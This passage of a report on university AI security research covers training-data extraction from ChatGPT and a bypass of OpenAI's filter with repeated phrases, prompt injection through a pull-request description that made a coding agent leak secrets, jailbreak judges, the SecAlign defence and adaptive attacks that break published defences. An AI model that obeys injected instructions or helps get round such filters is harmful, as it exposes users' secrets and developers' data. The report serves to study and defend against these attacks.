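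Ordinary tests would have missed most of the memorised text. When the team gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A related OpenAI model without conversational training completed 75%, so the conversational training had apparently hidden the memorised text without removing it.

The disclosure and the repairs took about six months:

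| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | Nasr notices the odd behaviour |
| 31 July | The team finds that some of the output matches a public training dataset |
| 30 August | The team sends OpenAI a draft of the paper |
| 28 November | The team publishes, after a 90-day wait |
| 4 January 2024 | Dropbox engineers observe a filter that blocks prompts repeating a single token |
| 24 January | Dropbox reports a way around the filter |
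| 29 January | Dropbox finds that OpenAI has blocked this too |

Soon after publication, ChatGPT began to warn users who asked it to repeat words endlessly that they might be breaking its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* noted that OpenAI's terms banned automated data extraction but did not mention repeated words.

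Dropbox tested the repair because it used OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), Breitenbach and Wood report that the filter blocked single repeated tokens, which the original study had focused on, but not repeated phrases of two or more tokens. They used such phrases to get GPT-3.5 to reproduce a program's documentation and GPT-4 to reproduce verses from Genesis. Both texts were already public, but OpenAI confirmed that the method extracted training data.

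The first filter matched the published attack so closely, including its focus on single tokens, that the study almost certainly prompted it. The link is about as clear as in the model-theft case, where OpenAI and Google changed the features the attack used.

The researchers never expected a filter to solve the problem. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes the exploit, which was the repeated word, from the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data and could be made to output it. A filter can block the exploit, but developers would have to change how they train models to remove the vulnerability.

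Later studies support this distinction. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks that undo a chatbot's training and recover thousands of training examples. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Yale gave four commercial models the opening words of books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. A jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, and the models reproduced 10% or less of most of the other books.

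Ahmed's team told the four developers about its method in September 2025 and found 90 days later that it still worked on some of the systems. This shows that more than two years after the first warning, companies were still selling models that could reproduce long passages of their training data. The study did not retest the 2023 repair, because it used different models, a different method and a different kind of text.

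### Academic tests before a release

Developers often publish their test results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Several of these tests come from universities. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025), for example, includes results on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test from UC Berkeley. But OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with its own forbidden requests and used its own graders, so readers cannot compare the results with scores in academic papers.

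In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported hacking scores of about 100% on Cybench, a set of contest puzzles assembled at Stanford, and 66% on Berkeley's CyberGym. The model had 30 attempts at each Cybench puzzle. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the company's hacking tests, meaning that they could no longer measure how capable it was. OpenAI has also reported a score on an academic test, CVE-Bench.

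Government institutes also adapt academic tests. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) describes using AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time. AgentDojo supplied ready-made tasks, but testing with only its published attacks would have made the agent look much safer than it was.

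These documents show that developers and governments use academic tests, but they offer much less evidence that the results change decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It mainly cited the serious vulnerabilities the model had found in widely used software, and the system card described Cybench as too easy to be informative. CyberGym scores also supported the decision, but Anthropic did not present them as the deciding factor.

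If a developer announced in advance which test score would delay a release, outsiders could see whether the test influenced the decision. Without that commitment, it is hard to tell whether a high score changed the decision or was only reported in a document written afterward.

### From a Berkeley defence to a Meta model

SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, grew out of earlier work at UC Berkeley. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed giving a model its instructions and the material it reads through separate channels. In an email assistant, the user's request would arrive in one channel and the fetched messages in the other. The model then needs training to obey only instructions in the first channel.

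Researchers from Meta joined the Berkeley group for *SecAlign* (2024), which provides this training. Each training example contains a user's request, some data with an injected instruction, and two answers. The good answer follows the user and the bad one follows the injection. Training minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))]),

where P is the probability that the model now gives an answer and P₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model's preferences count. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was, compared with the bad one.

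The first results showed good security and almost no loss of usefulness. But when *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a larger model and tested it as an agent, the model often did nothing. The injected instruction usually came last in the training data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request.

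The team moved nearly half of the injections to the beginning of the data. They also had the model write the example answers itself before training, because the old answers came from an outdated model that wrote in a different style. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
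| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Success of an adaptive attack using the model's weights, in a separate test | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The original SecAlign stopped every AgentDojo attack but left the agent almost useless. The improved version completed more tasks than the undefended model, apparently because it made fewer faulty tool calls. This gain seems specific to Llama 3.3, since three other models each lost about one or two percentage points on AgentDojo. The adaptive attack still succeeded almost half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that prompt injection "is not solved".

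Meta released the defended models under a licence that allows commercial use, so companies can deploy this academic defence. There is little evidence that many have done so. The page for the smaller version, *Meta-SecAlign-8B* by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, showed 1,048 downloads in a month and no hosting service for it. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers who wanted to attack the model.

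The idea may have had more influence than the models. Leading developers also train their models to give less authority to text from tools. But they keep most details of their defences private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they borrowed from Berkeley or reached a similar solution on their own.

### Researchers who start companies

Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon founded Gray Swan, which tests and protects AI systems. All three had worked on the 2023 suffix attack or closely related research. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists that attack along with well-known tests such as HarmBench, AgentHarm and Cybench. The list covers research that the company's people contributed to, including work led by other institutions and work from as early as 2018, before the company existed. It does not show who uses this research.

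Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) is better evidence of Gray Swan's influence, because it reports results on a prompt-injection test that the company developed and ran. Kolter, an academic who specializes in attacks on AI, also joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. The committee can delay a release, but its discussions are private.

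Yaron Singer, a computer science professor at Harvard, co-founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, a recent graduate. The company tested other companies' models for weaknesses and sold an "AI firewall", software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Cisco, the networking company, bought the firm in August 2024, and Singer became a vice-president there. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* also credits the firm with getting past safety software made by the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023. The article relies largely on Singer's account, and the writer discloses that she used to work for the company.

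Cisco valued the technology and the people enough to buy them, but the sale is not evidence of how many attacks the firewall stops or how much of it came from research at Harvard. Customers would need independent tests with adaptive attacks to measure how many it stops.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge put into use

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which paid teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech with partners including Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. Several of the other six finalists also came from universities.

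In the final, the seven systems found 54 vulnerabilities planted by the organisers and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. These 18 matter more for deployed software because the organisers could report them to the affected programs' maintainers.

The contest produced some real repairs, but the systems the teams published were hard for outsiders to run. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a follow-up project by members of Team Atlanta, reports that all seven depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. The researchers built a framework for running such systems elsewhere and adapted the winning system to it. The adapted system then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

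### Standards, laws and courts

University research has most clearly entered official guidance through NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which cites academic papers throughout. One of its authors, Alina Oprea, is a professor at Northeastern University. The January 2024 edition also had two authors from Robust Intelligence. Companies are not required to follow the document.

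Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to be protected against threats including data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Researchers had developed these concepts over many years, and the article's wording shows that legislators had absorbed them. However, the article cites no studies, so it does not show which papers influenced legislators. It also does not specify which defences are good enough.

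In November 2025, the regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the court's press release, information technology research had established that models can contain training data and that people can extract it. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the court found that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright. The case was under appeal when they published their study.

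Two American judgments had instead found that training a model can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Extraction research could supply such evidence in future cases, although extracting Harry Potter from a model does not prove that another author's book can be extracted. If courts demand changes to models because of such evidence, the research could affect how much models memorise as well as which prompts expose it.

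### Do repairs last?

Novee Security, which sells automated security testing, says it repeatedly broke the same coding agent as its developer repaired it. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee, described the work in July 2026 in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. The article quotes no reply from the developers.

Meged tested Claude Code Action, which lets Anthropic's coding agent work automatically on a software project. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project with a written description, and in the attack this description contained an injected instruction to run some commands. The agent's software approved the commands because they only read information. It then published the output on the project's page, as it normally would, and secrets leaked. Both steps looked reasonable alone, but no check covered the combination.

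Anthropic repaired each flaw and paid Meged a bounty each time. But he says each repair showed him what the software now allowed, and therefore where to look next. By the last round, he could still recover secrets without connecting to an outside computer or leaving anything in the logs. He argues that paying a bounty for each flaw encourages a company to consider it resolved while the underlying design stays the same, though he does not call the repairs careless, since each fixed the flaw he had reported.

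Meged proposes checking again whenever one part of the system uses another part's output. The software would then check whether a result is safe to publish, even if the command that produced it was safe to run. He reports related weaknesses in coding tools from Google and OpenAI, so the problem may be common in how companies build these agents.

The account leaves out how much work each attack took. If the first took an afternoon and the last took a month, the repairs made the agent considerably safer, even though none stopped attacks permanently. The repairs achieved little against a persistent attacker if every attack took only an afternoon.

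### What a count of patches leaves out

Counting repairs is easy, and a university could use the total to advertise its influence. The more important figure is

harm prevented = expected harm without the research − expected harm with it.

Nobody can observe the first term, because it depends on what would have happened if the researchers had done nothing. Suppose a lab reports two flaws and the developer repairs both. Criminals were about to exploit one, but nobody would have attacked the other, so only one repair prevented any harm. If the criminals find a similar flaw a week later, that repair prevented only a week's worth of attacks.

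Poor repairs can also increase the number of patches. Meged's findings led to several patches, but one thorough redesign might have improved security more and counted as a single patch. Publishing findings can also help attackers.

Even when a study clearly led to a repair, as in the ChatGPT case, it is uncertain what would have happened without the study. Nasr and colleagues report that several other people had noticed the strange behaviour by early August 2023 but had not realised that the model was reproducing training data. Somebody else might soon have realised this, so the study may only have brought the repair forward. It is also possible that a criminal would have realised it first and quietly collected personal details.

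A better measure would be how much effort the easiest working attack takes. A lab could give new teams the same budget before and after a repair and compare how long they take to break the system. Dropbox's engineers did something similar when they looked for gaps in OpenAI's filter, although they found their first successful phrase by chance. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how often attackers used the flaw before the repair. OpenAI could search its logs for prompts that repeated a word hundreds of times, but outside researchers cannot.

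## What access and legal protection do university researchers have?

If the doctoral student with the insurance-fraud jailbreak tests it from an ordinary customer account, the company can close the account because its terms of service forbid attempts to get past the model's safeguards. It could also sue her under anti-hacking laws, and prosecutors could in theory charge her. Even if her account stays open and nobody takes legal action, she cannot see the model's weights or the company's logs, and she may not be able to pay for enough queries. These problems need different remedies, because a promise not to sue would not reopen a closed account or give her access to weights and logs.

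### Terms of service and account bans

The first obstacle for most researchers is the AI company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work needed to find jailbreaks. A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Breaching that policy also breaches the terms of service, so the company can close the researcher's account or sue.

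The paper has 23 authors, most of them at US universities, and Shayne Longpre also led the later work on FLARE-AI. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. Midjourney repeatedly suspended co-author Reid Southen, an artist, after he tested whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening another account is difficult if the company has blocked their credit card and email address.

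A ban can also stop a lab's other projects if they use the same account. In informal conversations, researchers said that colleagues had picked milder topics, delayed publication or shared findings only with close contacts. The researchers interviewed had gone ahead with their research anyway, so the conversations cannot show how many others gave up. Some labs preferred Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers, where no company could cut off access during a test.

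The basic prohibitions have remained in place since the paper was published. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids jailbreaking without the company's approval. OpenAI also invites hackers acting in good faith to report security flaws, but a researcher who studies jailbreaks needs to check that the invitation covers that work. Companies revise these documents often, so a lab should save a copy of the terms in force on the day of each test.

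### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors asked companies for a legal safe harbor, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which protects them from bans.

Under the legal version, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised under computer-crime law and make no claim under copyright law. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

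The technical version covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also run an access programme with independent review, and could not reject a study because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The student could therefore ask the model for help with insurance fraud, which the usage policy forbids, but she would lose her protection if she sold the jailbreak to a fraudster.

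More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Several companies already had safe harbors at the time, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes their safe harbors unreliable when the company and the researcher disagree. The team found evidence of an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three of the seven companies it examined.

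OpenAI read an early draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues and, before the paper was published, extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous.

In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbor text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it is meant to give people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour the kind of protection that security researchers already had. That would fill the main gap in the 2024 safe harbors. But HackerOne cannot make promises for other companies, so the text protects the student only if the developer whose system she is testing adopts it.

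### Why companies restrict research

A company sees only a customer's requests, which may look the same whether they come from a student or a fraudster. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They used it to attack about 30 organisations. A filter that let requests through whenever somebody claimed to be doing research would have helped them.

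Giving access to real researchers also carries risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not get it back.

Longpre and colleagues reply that their safe harbor protects researchers based on their conduct, regardless of who they are, and that a court or reviewer would judge that conduct afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would not be protected. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, an older text for ordinary security research, similarly excludes research done for extortion.

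This works for lawsuits, where a judge has time to examine what happened, but less well for account bans. If a customer is collecting instructions for a weapon, the company has to decide quickly whether to cut off access, because a review a month later may come too late.

The team therefore also suggests that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and issue them access keys that the company could trace. Each body would answer for misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Companies would have less to review and fewer chances to show favouritism, provided they did not choose only a few friendly partners.

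Advance checks could shut out people like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him. It would make sense to reserve them for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. For insurance fraud, an ordinary account and a fair appeals process would probably be enough.

### Computer-crime law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

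It is unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to jailbreaks. A student who jailbreaks a model through a valid account only sends text, but she uses the model in a way its developer forbids. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not exceed their authorized access when they obtain information they are entitled to, even if their purpose is improper. The ruling makes it harder to base a hacking claim on a terms-of-service violation alone, though the case concerned a police database, not a language model.

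In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The research must serve solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to promote security. A test of whether instructions injected into emails can make an assistant leak data fits this definition well. A study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not, because racist advice is not clearly a security flaw.

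The policy does not stop companies from suing. Longpre and colleagues point out that when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking. Such a claim would probably worry a university more than a large newspaper, even if the university expected to win.

A company's safe harbor cannot rule out criminal charges either. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose, so the 2024 proposal also calls for government guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

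### The failed copyright exemption

Researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a company might argue that a jailbreak bypasses such a lock. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

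IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reports that Jonathan Weiss, rather than a university, petitioned for an exemption to cover research on bias in generative AI. Academics then supported the request. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records an August 2024 meeting where Klyman and Longpre, for a group of academic researchers, and the council, an industry group, argued for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research in general, which would have included studies of biased, sexual or copyright-infringing output.

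The Librarian refused the DMCA exemption in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register accepted that the research was important but found that the harm came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it.

The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, researchers do not violate Section 1201 just by using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, or by opening a new account after the company has closed the old one. The student therefore has much less to fear from copyright law than the petitioners had supposed. The company can still close the second account, which is the problem the technical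 safe harbor was meant to solve.

On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. This should preserve the exemption for good-faith security research until October 2030. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists four petitions to renew it, including one from the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin.

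The Office has sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026. A broader exemption for AI research would have to fall within one of those classes to take effect in October 2027.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has gone further than the US in specifying what outside evaluators should receive. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how they can do this. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal components and to a version without its safeguards.

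The code also contains a provision similar to the 2024 safe harbor. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data and endangering the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. In normal circumstances, that procedure may delay publication by at most 30 business days, compared with 90 days in the American proposal.

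The protection would probably not help the student, because it is for evaluators whom a company has admitted under its published criteria and concerns large-scale risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define "appropriate" access, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a study needs the weights.

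### Which kinds of access are dangerous?

Companies sometimes refuse access on security grounds without explaining the danger. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to make such decisions more precise. They consulted 39 experts and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it.

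The table shows their ratings for three kinds of access. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using the model for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
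| Accidental leaks | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access continuing after permission ends | Medium | – | High |

A relatively safe case would be a lab sending 1,000 questions about insurance fraud to a chatbot already on sale. The lab cannot alter the model or copy its weights. Despite the "high" rating for bypassing safeguards, excluding the lab would barely reduce the risk, because every paying customer has the same access. The company mainly has to make sure that the lab does not publish a working jailbreak too early.

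Letting a lab retrain an unreleased model to find out whether it has hidden dangerous abilities would be riskier. Retraining is a more informative test than asking the model questions, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor, and so could a thief with the lab's password. Giving the lab an isolated copy would protect the version that customers use. The copy would still need strong protection, since a stolen model without safeguards could do a lot of damage.

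The RUSI team recommends isolated copies, passwords that expire automatically and an agreed procedure for reporting dangerous findings. It also lists safe harbor clauses among the useful contract terms, so it treats security and legal protection as compatible.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured probabilities. The team calls them indicative, and there are few public incidents to check them against. Google, which decides whether outsiders may examine its models, supported the project. The matrix is still useful because it lets a lab ask which risk a company is worried about and offer a specific safeguard against that risk.

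### Computing power and access programmes

Permission to test a model is little use to a lab that cannot pay for the queries. Some developers offer credits or deeper access through researcher programmes. Longpre and colleagues found that companies often did not tell applicants they had been rejected, and that many researchers believed it helped to know somebody at OpenAI.

Public money can replace some of this support. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a government-led pilot, gives researchers computing power and credits from AI companies. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models and lets outside researchers inspect their internals remotely. In Britain, the University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with more than 5,000 AI chips.

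These resources let universities study large open models, but they do not provide access to closed models or to company records such as OpenAI's logs. Universities also have to compete for resources that a company can give to whomever it chooses, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Restricted hacking models

In 2026, AI companies began to restrict access to their models that were most capable of hacking. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. It named technology and security companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation as launch partners, but no universities.

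University researchers could also get access by working with a developer. The Berkeley-led ExploitGym team could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic took part in the study. This is much more limited than open access because it depends on a developer's interest in a particular project.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is easier to apply for. It offers access to models that refuse fewer legitimate security tasks. Individuals can apply by verifying their identity, and organisations can request access for a team. Academics can apply without being a large company's partner. This access matters for research because a lab that ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.5 from outside the programme would mostly measure OpenAI's default filters instead of the model's ability.

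### The order against foreign users

On 12 June 2026, after the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain activities. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Applying one to all foreigners, including those living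 in the United States, was unprecedented.

As written, the order would have split many university labs by nationality. An American doctoral student could have used Fable 5, but a German student in the same lab could not have, and nearly all staff at a lab in Munich or Toronto would have lost access. DW reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. In practice, the American student could not use the model either, because Anthropic cut off access for everyone.

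In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be awkward for a university, where students from many countries share accounts, computers and results. US export rules exclude research that scientists intend to publish, but the exclusion covers what the research produces and generally not a company's product that the researchers use, so a lab could not have relied on it to keep using the model.

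The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Foreign researchers can again use Fable 5 on the same terms as other customers, but the companies still decide who can join the restricted programmes. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

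Another private letter could interrupt a study with no warning to the university. A lab with foreign staff can partly protect itself by including an open-weight model in each project, since no company can switch off a copy the lab has already downloaded.

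## How far can the findings be trusted?

A lab with all the access it wants can still publish a misleading number. The judge that scores its attacks may count useless answers as successes, the attacks may be too weak, or the sample may be too small. The test may assume an attacker unlike any real one, and the model may have changed by the time the paper is read. The researchers may also have ties to the companies whose products they test.

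### Do the counted successes help an attacker?

In 2023, a research team claimed that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this at UC Berkeley, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). The original paper had printed the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers the Berkeley team obtained contained nothing usable.

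The team built a stricter judge, StrongREJECT. A language model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A model that cheerfully agrees and then writes nonsense scores about as low as one that refuses.

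To check the judge, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. Searching for stock refusal phrases overstated the average score by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to give high ranks to jailbreaks that people ranked low.

Crude scoring methods still overstate how often the translation trick works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested it on three small open-weight models. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by a phrase search and 2.7% when scored by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of eight attacks under the phrase search and last under the language model. On one of the three tested models, 31 of the 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

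Recent studies differ on how accurate the better judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montréal, compared four judges with human ratings of answers to common attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right little more than half the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two other sets of answers, and the best one agreed with people on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. HarmBench, a judge included in both studies, was 88.3% accurate on Mu's first set but only 45% to 58% accurate on some of the answers in the other study.

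The choice of answers explains much of the gap. The Munich and Montréal team asked people to rate only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the "coin flip" result describes hard cases. Mu's figures may make judges look too accurate. The best judge, JADES, came from the team that had assembled the first set of answers. In the second set, a judge that called every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

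Even so, the paper's counts imply that people considered only 22% of the flagged answers harmful, although its text gives the percentages the other way round. Counting every flagged answer as a success would have produced more than four apparent successes for every real one.

Repeated attempts make such errors worse. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and a judge wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless ones, the lowest rate on Mu's first set. If a lab makes ten attempts at each goal and counts any flag as a success, it will report a success rate of

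1 − 0.942¹⁰ ≈ 45%,

provided the errors are independent. This helps to explain a result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. On one model, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request looked the most successful until the team corrected for the judge's errors, and then it looked the least successful.

People can correct for a judge's errors by checking a sample of the study's own answers. If the judge flags 60 of 100 answers as successes and people confirm 40% of the flags, the corrected number of successes is 24. The lab should also check some unflagged answers, because the judge may have missed successes. Accuracy measured elsewhere is a poor substitute for these checks. Lempinen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92% for their judge, but it counted 41 more successes than they did among their 225 scripted attacks, so its accuracy on those attacks was at most 82%.

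### Defences that fail against a better attack

A lab that proposes a defence often tests it with attacks that others have already published. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, Northeastern University and several smaller organisations.

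The table shows some of the defences against prompt injection. A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Defence | Approach | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the fetched text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
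| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | – | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The AgentDojo researchers doubted in 2024 that repeating the user's request would stop an attacker who knew about it, and these results support that doubt. The result for Meta-SecAlign is also much worse than the 47% its own developers found with an adaptive attack in a different test.

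Three of the four kinds of attack were automated. A program proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, one automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. Although this compares one program with many people, it shows that a defence can survive an automated attack and still be weak. The team checked its successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the results.

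These tests do not measure how much a defence slows attackers down. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. They accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attacks. The 12 defences also did not include CaMeL, the design that limits what an agent may do with untrusted data, so the results provide little evidence about that approach.

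The team recommends that academics who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand and make it easy for others to try. A lab could also plot the attack success rate against the number of attempts to show whether the defence stops attacks or only delays them.

### What does a clean record prove?

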